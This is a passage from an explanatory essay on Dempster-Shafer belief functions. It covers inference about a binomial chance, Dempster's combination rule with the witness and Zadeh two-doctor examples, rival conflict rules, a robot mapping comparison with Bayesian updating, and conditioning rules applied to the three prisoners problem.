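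2. After seeing the results, we know that θ is at least as large as the numbers behind the seven successes and smaller than the numbers behind the three failures. Such a θ exists only if the successes have the seven lowest numbers.
3. There are 120 equally likely choices for which seven trials have the lowest numbers, and only one fits the results. We remove the others. This doesn't change the distribution of the ten numbers in order of size, because their sizes are independent of which trial has which number.
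4. So θ lies between the 7th and the 8th of ten ordered random numbers.

The data imply that θ is at least 1/2 if the 7th number is at least 1/2, which means that at most six of the ten numbers are below 1/2. They leave θ ≥ 1/2 possible if the 8th number is above 1/2, which means that at most seven are below it. Each number is as likely to be below 1/2 as above it, so we can count as we would for ten tosses of a fair coin:

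Bel(θ ≥ 1/2) = 848/1024 ≈ 0.83

Pl(θ ≥ 1/2) = 968/1024 ≈ 0.95

The difference of about 0.12 is the probability that exactly seven numbers are below 1/2, in which case the interval for θ extends to both sides of 1/2.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior treats θ as an eleventh number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Seven of the other ten are below θ, so θ is the 8th smallest of the eleven. It is at least 1/2 if at most seven of the eleven are below 1/2, which has probability 1816/2048, or about 0.89. This probability is exactly halfway between the belief and the plausibility.

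Other priors can give results outside that range. For example, someone whose prior is a uniform one updated on 49 successes and 49 failures, and so concentrated around 1/2, gets about 0.65 after the ten trials. Dempster's two numbers represent what the ten trials support without any prior, so they do not limit what a Bayesian may conclude. Before any trials, the interval for θ runs from 0 to 1 and the belief function is vacuous. The belief function becomes more precise as trials accumulate. The gap between belief and plausibility for "θ is at least 0.7" is about 0.27 after seven successes in ten, but only 0.03 after 700 in a thousand.

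However, the ten random numbers are invented, and a different invention can fit the same trials. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, a survey of the field, considers this a fundamental difficulty, since nobody can observe the random input and the statistical model doesn't determine it. For instance, a single random number could fix the total number of successes. We can divide the line from 0 to 1 into eleven stretches, one for each total from 0 to 10 in increasing order, each as long as that total's probability given θ. We again get 0.83 and 0.95 for θ ≥ 1/2, but the belief that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.32 with ten numbers and 0.30 with one. The difference is small, but we can't use the data to decide which figure is right.

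### Aitchison's objection

Dempster had a more general model for trials with any number of possible outcomes. Shafer found postulates that implied this model but never published the proof, partly because of an objection that the statistician John Aitchison raised in the discussion of a 1968 paper by Dempster. As Shafer recalls it, the objection was that an observation can change the upper and lower probabilities of two hypotheses even if it is equally probable under both. Such an observation reduces the uncertainty about the hypotheses without favouring either.

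An urn contains either amber and blue balls in equal numbers or amber and clear balls in equal numbers, and we have no evidence about which. Someone draws an amber ball. The chance of drawing amber was 1/2 under both hypotheses, so a Bayesian's probabilities for the two hypotheses do not change.

In this case, Dempster's model works as if each of the three colours were given a random number, and the ball had whichever of the urn's two colours had the lower number. All orderings of the three numbers are equally likely.

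| Position of amber's number | Probability | Urns that would yield amber |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1/3 | Both |
| Above clear, below blue | 1/6 | Amber and blue |
| Above blue, below clear | 1/6 | Amber and clear |
| Highest | 1/3 | Neither |

The last row contradicts the draw, so we remove it and divide the other rows' probabilities by 2/3. The belief for each urn rises from 0 to 1/4, and the plausibility falls from 1 to 3/4.

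Suppose we put the ball back after each draw, and the first ten draws are all amber. Either urn alone would yield this result with probability (1/2)¹⁰, and the random numbers fit both urns at once with probability (1/3)¹⁰. The belief in each urn is therefore ((1/2)¹⁰ − (1/3)¹⁰) / (2 × (1/2)¹⁰ − (1/3)¹⁰), or about 0.496, and its plausibility is about 0.504. The ten draws reveal nothing about which urn it is, yet they have turned complete ignorance into a belief of almost 1/2 in each. This is a serious problem for a theory whose defenders want to distinguish ignorance from equal division. Shafer conceded the point when the statistician Dennis Lindley put Aitchison's example to him in 1973.

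### Building belief from likelihoods

Shafer's 1976 book uses a simpler method. The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability of the observed data given that value. The plausibility of a single value is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any value, and the plausibility of a set is the highest plausibility (strictly, the supremum) among its members. Belief follows from Bel(A) = 1 − Pl(¬A).

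For seven successes in ten trials, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is highest at θ = 0.7. At θ = 1/2, the likelihood is 44% of its maximum. The hypothesis θ < 1/2 therefore has a plausibility of 0.44, and θ ≥ 1/2 has a belief of 0.56.

| Method | Belief in θ ≥ 1/2 | Plausibility of θ ≥ 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random numbers | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood | 0.56 | 1 |
| Uniform prior | 0.89 | 0.89 |

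This method avoids Aitchison's objection. The two urns have the same likelihood after any number of amber draws, so each keeps a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. According to Cuzzolin, Denœux derives the method from three requirements: the belief function must depend only on the likelihood, give the usual Bayesian result when combined with a prior, and be the least committed belief function that meets the first two.

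But the method can give different answers depending on whether we analyse the trials together or one at a time. For a single success, the likelihood is θ, and the method gives the same belief function as Dempster's random number. The two belief functions also match for a single failure. If we analyse the ten trials separately and combine the results by Dempster's rule, we get 0.83 and 0.95, whereas analysing them together gives 0.56 and 1. Cuzzolin calls this kind of conflict with the combination rule a major objection.

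In a paper he presented in 1982, Shafer concluded that no method was right for every problem and that the choice should depend on the evidence for the statistical model. If the model comes from a known distribution of measurement errors, Fisher's argument is appropriate. If each value of θ is a disease that doctors have long experience with, a method from Smets's dissertation may be more suitable. Dempster's general model might be right when we know only that the outcomes are random, and scanty evidence may justify only the likelihood method.

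Shafer also came to doubt the problem itself. It assumes we know that θ governs the trials but don't know its value, and he wondered what evidence could put us in that position.

### The methods now in use

Cuzzolin's survey finds no settled method. Dempster's approach requires no prior and agrees with Bayesian results when there is one, but its calculations often require computer simulation. Weak belief, a later variant, replaces each random number with a set of numbers around it. This widens the interval for θ and lowers the beliefs, but it adds a further choice that the data don't determine.

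Larry Wasserman's approach starts from a set of priors and updates each one by Bayes's theorem. Cuzzolin calls it sound but says it has not been widely adopted. It isn't designed specifically for belief functions, and treating belief functions as sets of probabilities conflicts with Dempster's rule.

Other statisticians start from how often a method would be right in repeated use. In a confidence structure, the belief in a set of values must not exceed how often the procedure would produce a set containing the true value. The binomial example has a guarantee of this kind. If θ is below 1/2, at most 5% of samples will give a belief of 0.95 or more that θ ≥ 1/2. Cuzzolin finds confidence structures promising but objects that the statistician still has to design the random set.

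He considers the likelihood method widely supported but limited, because it produces only consonant belief functions. He prefers a "belief likelihood", which replaces the probability each θ gives to the data with a belief function over the possible data. It requires no invented random numbers and can represent imprecise observations. But for ordinary trials with a precise chance of success, it is just the usual likelihood, and turning that into a belief about θ still requires another rule, such as one Smets proposed.

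## Combining independent evidence: Dempster's rule

In Smets's murder example, a witness with a reliability of 0.7 says that the killer is male. A second witness, with a reliability of 0.6, then comes forward. To combine their testimony, Dempster's rule assumes that whether one witness is reliable is independent of whether the other is, so the probability of each combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

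If the second witness also says "male", the testimony leaves the killer's sex open only when both witnesses are unreliable. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the belief in "male" is 0.88, as it would be under Hooper's rule.

If the second witness says "female", there are four cases:

| First witness ("male") | Second witness ("female") | Probability | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
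| Reliable | Reliable | 0.42 | Nothing |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.28 | Male |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.18 | Female |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.12 | Male or female |

The witnesses can't both be reliable, so we remove the first row and divide the other probabilities by 0.58. The masses are then about 0.48 for "male", 0.31 for "female" and 0.21 for the whole frame. The contradiction also lowers the probability that the first witness is reliable from 0.7 to 0.48, and that the second is reliable from 0.6 to 0.31.

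### The general rule

For any two mass functions m₁ and m₂, we intersect every focal set of one with every focal set of the other and multiply their masses. The conflict K is the total for pairs that have no answer in common:

K = the sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B with A ∩ B = ∅

The combined mass of a non-empty set C is:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(C) = [the sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all A and B with A ∩ B = C] / (1 − K)

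If K = 1, the sources contradict each other completely and the rule gives no result. Otherwise we can combine any number of sources in any order. Combining a belief function with the vacuous one leaves it unchanged, but combining it with itself usually changes it. Two copies of the first witness's testimony would give "male" a belief of 0.91, because the rule treats the second copy as new evidence.

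Multiplying commonalities is a quicker way to calculate the result. Smets defines the commonality of a set A as the total mass on sets that contain all of A. An intersection contains A exactly when both of the original sets do, so the combined commonality is the product of the two original ones, divided by 1 − K. The commonality of a single answer is its plausibility, so the plausibilities of single answers combine the same way. The first witness gives "male" and "female" plausibilities of 1 and 0.3, and the contradicting witness gives them 0.4 and 1. The products are 0.4 and 0.3, and dividing by 0.58 gives 0.69 and 0.52.

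### Combining with a precise prior

A precise probability has all its mass on single answers. Intersecting a single answer with another set gives either that answer or nothing, so combining a precise prior with any belief function gives another precise probability. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its prior probability times its plausibility under the new evidence.

Dempster's rule gives the same result as Bayes's theorem when it combines a prior probability distribution with a belief function whose plausibilities are proportional to the likelihoods. Suppose one person in ten has a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. After a positive test, multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "ill" and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "healthy". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives "ill" a probability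 of about 0.31.

When there is a prior, the result doesn't depend on how the evidence distributes its mass over larger sets. The likelihood method and Dempster's method with ten random numbers therefore give different results for a chance of success only when there is no prior.

Testimony is less straightforward. With an even prior, Dempster's rule gives "male" a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.77, after the first witness testifies. The Bayesian calculation in Smets's example gave 0.85, which is correct if an unreliable witness says "male" half the time, whatever the killer's sex. The likelihoods are then 0.85 and 0.15. The result from Dempster's rule is correct if an unreliable witness always says "male", which makes the likelihoods 1 and 0.3.

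Under the rule, the even prior also counts as evidence against the witness. A reliable report of "male" contradicts half of the prior, so the probability that the witness is reliable falls from 0.7 to 0.54. It would stay at 0.7 if a vacuous belief function replaced the prior.

### What counts as independent

In his 1976 book, Shafer requires the two belief functions to come from "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and the frame to be detailed enough to show how they interact. Suppose both witnesses saw the killer under the same street lamp, which was working with probability 0.8. In good light, the first is reliable with probability 0.875 and the second with probability 0.75, but in the dark neither is reliable. Their overall reliabilities are still 0.7 and 0.6, but if both say "male", the belief should be 0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.25), or about 0.78, instead of 0.88.

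Treating the lamp as a separate item of evidence removes this dependence, because each witness is then assessed only for reliability in good light. Shafer showed in a 1984 working paper how to sort dependent evidence into independent items in this way, but the method requires the analyst to know about the lamp.

*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* replaces the products with any joint assignment of mass to pairs of focal sets, which makes Dempster's rule one choice among many. The reliability of each witness is then not enough to determine the result. If two witnesses with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 both say "male", the belief in "male" can range from 0.7 to 1. If the second witness says "female" instead, it can range from 0.25 to 0.57.

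Smets admits that "distinct" is an ill-defined concept, but he describes a common way to get independence wrong. One investigator combines the testimony of witnesses 1 and 2, another combines that of witnesses 2 and 3, and a third person combines the investigators' conclusions, which counts witness 2 twice. If all three witnesses agree and each has a reliability of 0.5, the belief should be 0.875, but the third person gets 0.94. For someone who knows that the evidence overlaps but not where, Smets suggests a cautious alternative, which is to use the least committed belief function that could result from adding evidence to either investigator's conclusion. This gives only 0.75, as if both investigators had used the same evidence.

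Seidenfeld complained that Shafer offered no test for independence, whereas Bayesian theory "provides the machinery for deciding whether the data are mutually independent". A Bayesian with a joint probability for both witnesses' reports can check whether it equals the product of the separate probabilities. The two belief functions about the killer's sex don't contain the information needed for such a check.

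Shafer answers that Bayesian conditioning rests on the same kind of judgement. Thomas Bayes considered a bet on A that is off unless B happens, and argued that someone who learns B should adopt the probability implied by that bet. According to Shafer, this is right only if learning B is independent of the uncertainties in the bet, which the formula can't establish. For example, if a jailer tells a prisoner that another prisoner, b, will die, the first prisoner has to consider why the jailer named b before he can condition on b's death.

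This answers the charge that only Dempster's rule requires an intuitive judgement, but the Bayesian still has a practical advantage. When two reports turn out to be dependent, someone with a joint probability can calculate the right answer from it, while someone with two belief functions has to divide up the evidence differently.

Later work states the required judgements more exactly. Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, derives the rule from two assumptions that make the requirement of independence explicit. Shafer (2010), in *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief*, argues that the rule needs judgements of irrelevance of the same general form as those behind Bayesian updating. He grants that these judgements are clearly wrong in some cases and that applications would benefit from checking them systematically. Independence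 is still a common starting assumption, even in models designed for contradictory evidence, such as the one Manes (2026) extends in *Updating Uncertain Evidence*.

Some supporters of belief functions would prefer not to use Dempster's rule. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) gives the example of two sources that agree about a coin's bias. If both give heads 2/3, the rule multiplies their values to get 4/9 for heads and 1/9 for tails, then normalizes to give heads 4/5, a stronger bias than either source reported. According to the paper, this happens because the rule treats the sources as describing two independent phenomena when they describe the same one. For a coin with the reported bias, 4/5 is the probability that two tosses both land heads, given that they land the same way.

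A defender of the rule can reply that the sources aren't distinct, because the uncertainty in both comes from the same future toss. That seems correct, but it means that we can't tell from the masses alone whether to use the rule. Two witnesses who each gave "heads" a belief of 2/3 because they were fallible observers of a past toss could supply independent evidence.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All the other products pair incompatible diagnoses, so the conflict K is 0.9999. Dividing by 1 − K gives the tumour a mass of 0.0001/0.0001 = 1.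 The rule therefore makes the tumour certain, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, points out that Dempster's rule gives the tumour a mass of 1 whatever positive mass each doctor gives it. The result is the same whether the doctors give it one in a million or one in two.

A first reply is that precise probabilities give the same result. Each doctor assigns mass only to single diagnoses, so each has an ordinary probability distribution. Multiplying the two distributions and dividing by the total also gives the tumour a probability of 1. A Bayesian who knew that both doctors had started from the same prior would divide each product by that prior, but the tumour's probability would still be 1. The first doctor gave concussion a probability of 0 and the second gave meningitis 0, so if both are right, the tumour is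 the only diagnosis left.

This reply attributes the problem to the zeros and shows that Bayesians face it too. Accepting it means conceding that Dempster's rule is no safer than multiplying probabilities, and it gives no reason to treat the patient for a tumour.

Zadeh wanted to restrict the rule. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), a paper from 1986, represents two sources as two columns of a database table and allows their combination only if they could come from a table without conflict. In effect, there must be some way to pair the sources' masses without pairing incompatible sets. That is impossible for the doctors. It is also impossible when one witness says "male" with a reliability of 0.7 and another says "female" with a reliability of 0.6, because the reliabilities add up to more than 1. The restriction therefore avoids the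 doctors example only by also excluding ordinary contradictory testimony, which is a serious drawback. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013) replied with a different database model, in which Zadeh's conclusion doesn't affect the rule.

### Discounting a source

The second reply is that nobody should treat a doctor as infallible. To discount a source with a reliability of 0.9, we multiply all its masses by 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on the whole frame. The first doctor's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for the tumour and 0.1 for the frame. The second doctor's are the same, with concussion in place of meningitis.

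Meningitis now keeps some support because the second doctor may be unreliable, which gives it a product of 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891. Concussion has the same product because the first doctor may be unreliable. The products for the tumour add up to only about 0.0019. After normalisation, meningitis and concussion have masses of about 0.47 each, and the tumour has about 0.01.

| Reliability of each doctor | Belief in the tumour |
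|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 |

Assuming that a doctor is wrong for unknown reasons in one case out of a hundred is enough to remove the strange result. The exact reliability hardly matters within a realistic range.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting must not be used as an ad hoc repair after the rule has given a bad answer. It also questions how anyone could justify a threshold for too much conflict. If the threshold were 0.70, a conflict of 0.7001 would require a repair, but one of 0.6999 would not.

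The first objection holds against someone who discounts only after seeing the tumour diagnosis, but not against someone who discounts every fallible source from the start and so needs no threshold. The defender does concede that the masses in Zadeh's example aren't suitable inputs as they stand, so the rule depends on a prior assessment of the sources, which the rule itself can't provide.

A related reply changes what the doctors' statements mean. *Zadeh Example*, a worked demonstration for the statistical software R, remodels the case so that meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99 and the tumour has only 0.019. The philosopher and computer scientist Rolf Haenni also defended the rule by reinterpreting the example. *DSmT* objects that this solves a modified problem and leaves Zadeh's original open. The objection is correct, but it is serious only if real doctors' opinions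 have the form Zadeh gave them.

### Leaving conflict on the empty set

Smets's transferable belief model changes the rule itself by omitting the division by 1 − K, so the conflict stays on the empty set. The doctors' opinions then give the tumour a mass of 0.0001 and the empty set 0.9999. Such a large mass on the empty set is a sign that something has gone wrong.

Others move the conflict elsewhere. Ronald Yager's rule puts it on the whole frame. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule puts each conflicting product on the union of the two sets, so when one doctor says "meningitis" and the other "concussion", the product supports "meningitis or concussion". *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares these rules on a milder version with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. For Zadeh's original numbers, the results are:

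| Rule | Mass on the tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | None |
| Smets | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the whole frame |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each pair that includes the tumour |

Dubois and Prade's result looks the most sensible, but under both of the last two rules, the answer depends on the order in which sources are combined. Suppose three sources say "male", "female" and "male", each with certainty. Combining the first two gives the whole frame, and adding the third then makes "male" certain. Combining the two "male" sources first and adding "female" last gives the whole frame instead.

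Smets avoids this problem, since his rule, like Dempster's, gives the same result in any order. The two rules are very close. *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) calls the division "essentially irrelevant" to combining evidence, and leaving it until the end doesn't change the answer. But Smets still has to divide by 1 minus the mass on the empty set to get the pignistic probabilities he uses for decisions, as *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out. The tumour then gets a probability of 0.0001/0.0001 = 1 again. Smets's reply therefore gives the patient's family a warning about the conflict, but if they bet anyway, they will still bet on the tumour.

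For Smets, mass on the empty set measures contradiction, but it can also mean that the true answer may be missing from the frame. In that case, the doctors would disagree because the patient has a fourth disease that neither has considered.

Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, develops this second reading. He treats conflicting evidence as a measure of the fear that something nobody has yet imagined may happen, such as a new kind of financial crisis. Mass on the whole frame, by contrast, concerns only the possibilities already listed. Fioretti doesn't allow a catch-all answer such as "something else", because it would only appear to make the list complete. For the same reason, he objects to redistributing the conflict among the listed answers, since it may belong to none of them.

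Conflict between sources is an unreliable sign that the list of possibilities is incomplete. If a witness with reliability 0.7 says that a coin landed heads and another with reliability 0.6 says tails, the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The obvious explanation is that one of them is mistaken, and there is no reason to suspect a third outcome. Two doctors can also agree on the wrong disease because neither has heard of the right one, and then there is no conflict even though a possibility is missing.

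Fioretti writes that the mass on the empty set shrinks to zero at the end of a detective story. Under Smets's rule, new evidence can add to that mass but never reduce it, because the intersection of the empty set with any set is empty. To bring it to zero, the detective has to think of the missing possibility, add it to the frame and assess the evidence again. On this reading, the conflict may be a sign that an investigator should reconsider the list of answers, but the calculation can't identify what is missing from it.

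### A controlled comparison with Bayesian updating

Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, tested how much the choice of rule matters in practice, which these arguments don't settle. They used robots that map buildings with laser scanners. The map is a grid of cells, each either occupied or free. One robot uses the Bayesian method and adds the logarithms of the odds from each observation, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The other uses Dempster's rule to combine masses on "occupied", "free" and the whole frame.

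Earlier comparisons had set the strength of a single observation separately for each method, so any difference might have come from the settings. In Berlenko and Krinkin's first experiment with several robots, belief functions gave 12% sharper boundaries between occupied and free space, but after they matched the settings, belief functions gave boundaries that were 22% less sharp.

The two methods were matched so that a single observation gave the same probability in both when the mass on the whole frame was split equally. A laser hit gives the Bayesian robot a probability of 0.88 that the cell is occupied, so the matching masses are 0.76 on "occupied" and 0.24 on the frame, because 0.76 plus half of 0.24 is 0.88. Any difference in the results must then come from how the methods treat repeated observations.

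With this matching, the Bayesian method did better on every measure in all 15 simulated runs of each experiment. With one robot, it classified 99.25% of cells correctly, against 99.12% for Dempster's rule. With three robots, it classified 98.5% correctly, against 97.4%. On laser data from two real buildings, it was more accurate by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The difference hardly mattered for finding a route. Both maps gave a route for 99.8% of 500 random journeys, and 76% of the routes were identical.

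The matching is a better explanation for the Bayesian advantage than Dempster's division by 1 − K, which Berlenko and Krinkin consider the main cause. The division multiplies all the masses by the same number, so it can't change the ratio between "occupied" and "free". A hit multiplies the Bayesian odds by about 7.4. With masses of 0.76 and 0.24, "occupied" has a plausibility of 1 and "free" has 0.24, so the same hit multiplies the ratio of their plausibilities by only about 4.2. Evidence from repeated observations therefore accumulates more slowly under Dempster's rule, even though the first observation gives the same probability in both methods.

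A second test supports this explanation. Berlenko and Krinkin also matched the methods by relative plausibility, using masses of 0.865 and 0.135 for a hit, which gives a ratio of 7.4. Since plausibilities of single answers multiply under Dempster's rule, their ratio should equal the Bayesian odds after any number of observations. In the single-robot simulation, the two methods were equally accurate to within 0.0001, though Dempster's rule gave slightly sharper boundaries. The paper is inconsistent about which method had the smaller squared error, but by its sign convention the figures favour Dempster's rule.

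On a frame with two answers, then, Dempster's rule makes no difference to the relative plausibilities. The measured differences come from how one sets the masses and converts them back into single probabilities. The experiments don't test frames with more answers or score the gap between belief and plausibility.

Berlenko and Krinkin prove that on a two-answer frame, every informative but fallible observation narrows that gap, even one that contradicts all the earlier ones. On such a frame, the gap therefore cannot reveal moving objects in the way some researchers had hoped, by staying wide when observations contradict each other. In the murder example, the witnesses' separate testimonies left 0.3 and 0.4 on the whole frame, and combining them left only 0.21, even though they contradicted each other.

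## Learning that a proposition is true: two rules of conditioning

Unlike the robots' fallible laser readings, some evidence establishes that a proposition B is true, such as an alibi that rules out one of the suspects. A Bayesian then conditions on B, changing the probability of A to P(A ∩ B)/P(B). Several rules extend this formula to belief functions. They agree with it when the belief function is a precise probability, but otherwise they can give very different answers.

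### The two rules

Dempster's conditioning is the special case of Dempster's rule in which the second source puts all its mass on B. Every focal set shrinks to the part of it inside B, and any focal set with no such part drops out. We then divide the remaining masses by their total, Pl(B), which gives:

Pl(A|B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B)

The new belief in A is 1 minus the new plausibility of ¬A.

Smets continues his murder example with two male suspects, Phil and Tom. Suppose the only other suspect is a woman, Ann. The testimony that the killer is male puts a mass of 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on the whole frame. If Phil then turns out to have an alibi, the 0.7 moves to {Tom} and the 0.3 to {Tom, Ann}, so the belief that Tom did it rises from 0 to 0.7.

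The second rule treats a belief function as a summary of a set of probabilities. A precise probability is compatible with Bel if it gives every proposition at least as much as Bel does, and therefore no more than Pl does. We condition each compatible probability on B in the ordinary way and take the lowest and highest results. Fagin and Halpern derived formulas that make a search unnecessary, and Jaffray later worked out the corresponding masses:

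Bel(A|B) = Bel(A ∩ B) / (Bel(A ∩ B) + Pl(¬A ∩ B))

Pl(A|B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / (Pl(A ∩ B) + Bel(¬A ∩ B))

The first formula works because P(A|B) is lowest when P(A ∩ B) is as small as possible and P(¬A ∩ B) is as large as possible, and a single compatible probability achieves both. It assigns each focal set's mass to an answer in ¬A ∩ B if the set contains one, and otherwise to an answer outside B if the set contains one. It assigns mass to A ∩ B only from focal sets that lie entirely inside A ∩ B.

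Fagin and Halpern require Bel(B) to be above 0, so that no compatible probability gives B a value of 0. They proved that conditioning this way always produces another belief function, and noticed that essentially the same formula was already in Dempster's 1967 paper. The rule is usually called the generalised Bayes rule.

In the murder example, "not Phil" has a belief of 0, so we must exclude any compatible probability that makes Phil's guilt certain. The generalised Bayes rule then gives Tom a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, the same as before the alibi. The belief is 0 because one compatible probability puts all of the 0.7 on Phil and the 0.3 on Ann, so clearing Phil leaves only Ann. In *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, Dubois and Prade (1990) point out that the rule returns complete ignorance whenever neither A ∩ B nor ¬A ∩ B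 had any belief beforehand, which they call "oblivion rather than learning".

The rule does allow for the real possibility that Phil's alibi discredits the witness, as it would if the man the witness described was almost certainly Phil. Dempster's conditioning keeps the witness's reliability at 0.7 in any case, which is a substantive assumption.

### Three prisoners

In the three prisoners problem from an earlier section, a random draw has spared one of the prisoners a, b and c. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer answers "b". The jailer has a choice only if a is the survivor, and then says "b" with unknown probability α.

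We can write each possibility as a pair, with the survivor first and the name the jailer gives second. The four pairs are (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) and (c, b). Since α is unknown, we assign a mass of 1/3 to the set containing the first two. Each of the other pairs has a mass of 1/3.

Under Dempster's conditioning, the answer "b" eliminates (b, c) and shrinks {(a, b), (a, c)} to (a, b), which keeps the set's full mass of 1/3. Since (c, b) also has mass 1/3, normalising gives each of them 1/2. The belief and plausibility that prisoner a will live both rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

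"a lives and the jailer says b" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/3, while "a dies and the jailer says b" has 1/3 for both. From these values, the generalised Bayes rule gives "a lives" a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2 once the jailer has said b. These are the lowest and highest values of the Bayesian answer, α/(1 + α), as α goes from 0 to 1.

| Assumption or rule | a's chance after "b" | a's chance after "c" |
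|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (says "b" whenever possible) | 1/2 | 0 |
| α = 3/4 | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| α = 1/2 (chooses at random) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| α = 0 (says "c" whenever possible) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dempster's conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Generalised Bayes rule | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |

The table shows why Dempster's rule gives 1/2. As Fagin and Halpern explain, the rule works as if the jailer said "b" whenever possible. By symmetry, after the answer "c" it works as if the jailer said "c" whenever possible, but no jailer can do both.

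The rule can also be described as a choice among the compatible probabilities. In *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grove and Halpern (1998) discuss a method by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler that keeps only the probabilities that made the observation most likely and conditions them. The answer "b" has probability (1 + α)/3, which is highest at α = 1, so this method also gives 1/2. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that their method is equivalent to Dempster's conditioning under certain assumptions.

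Conditioning every compatible probability has less support than conditioning a single one, though it may seem the obvious generalisation of Bayes. Van Fraassen proved that, for a single probability, conditioning is the only rule that makes the learned proposition certain and does not depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. Grove and Halpern show that many rules for sets of probabilities meet both requirements. They needed five more postulates to single out conditioning, and they concede that their list is less compelling than van Fraassen's.

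### Sure loss and dilation

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, use the prisoners to compare three kinds of unsettling change. Each is a change that happens whichever member of a list of exclusive and exhaustive propositions one learns:

- Sure loss: the new interval from belief to plausibility lies entirely above the old one, or entirely below it.
- Dilation: the new interval contains the old one and is wider.
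- Contraction: the new interval lies within the old one and is narrower.

Dempster's conditioning produces a sure loss here. Suppose a friend outside the prison shares a's opinions and is willing to bet on them. Before the jailer speaks, the friend values a ticket that pays £1 if a dies at about 67p, and buys it for 65p. Whichever answer the jailer gives, the friend then values a ticket that pays £1 if a lives at 50p, and buys it for 45p. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the friend has spent £1.10 to receive £1.

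The problem arises even if no one is willing to bet. An ordinary probability is a weighted average of the values it might take after the answer, so if it would be 1/2 after either answer, it must be 1/2 beforehand, not 1/3. Prisoner a could also reach 1/2 without asking, by imagining the conversation. Prisoners b and c could do the same, and their three probabilities of being the only survivor would then add up to 3/2.

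The generalised Bayes rule never causes a sure loss. Some compatible probability gives A its lowest value, Bel(A). Bel(A) is an average of that probability's conditional values for A, so those values can't all be higher than Bel(A). The new beliefs in A are no higher than these conditional values, so they can't all exceed Bel(A) either. By the same reasoning, the new plausibilities can't all be lower than Pl(A). Together, these two results also rule out contraction.

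But the rule dilates a's chance from exactly 1/3 to the interval from 0 to 1/2, whichever name the jailer gives. This looks bad because the 1/3 came from a known random draw, and a could foresee losing it. One would expect an uninformative answer to leave a's opinion unchanged. If the friend buys a ticket only when the lower value exceeds the price, the friend would buy a 30p ticket on a's survival before the conversation but refuse it afterwards.

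Gong and Meng trace the dilation to the same kind of incompatible assumptions. A chance of 0 after "b" requires α = 0, while a chance of 0 after "c" requires α = 1. If a's chance after "b" is x, then after "c" it must be (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x), so the chances in the two intervals can't vary independently. In the table, each definite habit that raises a's chance after one name lowers it after the other. The wide interval therefore means that the answer may be good or bad news and a can't tell which. That seems a reasonable belief about a jailer of unknown habits, provided one remembers how the two intervals are linked. Dempster's 1/2 can't be defended this way, because no single habit would justify that definite figure after both answers.

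Dilation can arise with ordinary missing data, and sometimes under Dempster's conditioning too. In a hypothetical poll of Gong and Meng's, people say whether they favour Clinton or Trump and which party they identify with, but some skip one question or both. The answers leave Clinton's share between 0.30 and 0.70. Learning a voter's party changes the interval as follows, and by the poll's symmetry it makes no difference which party it is:

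| Rule | Clinton's interval |
|---|---|
| Before learning the party | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Generalised Bayes | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Dempster | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Geometric | 0.33 to 0.67 |

The geometric rule, proposed by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti, keeps only the focal sets that lie entirely inside B. It contracts the interval in the poll. Gong and Meng prove that, when one learns whether a single proposition is true, the geometric rule contracts any interval that Dempster's rule dilates, and vice versa. In the prison example, the geometric rule keeps only (c, b) after the answer "b", which reduces a's chance to 0. The answer "c" also reduces a's chance to 0, so the rule causes a sure loss in the opposite direction.

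### The price of avoiding a sure loss

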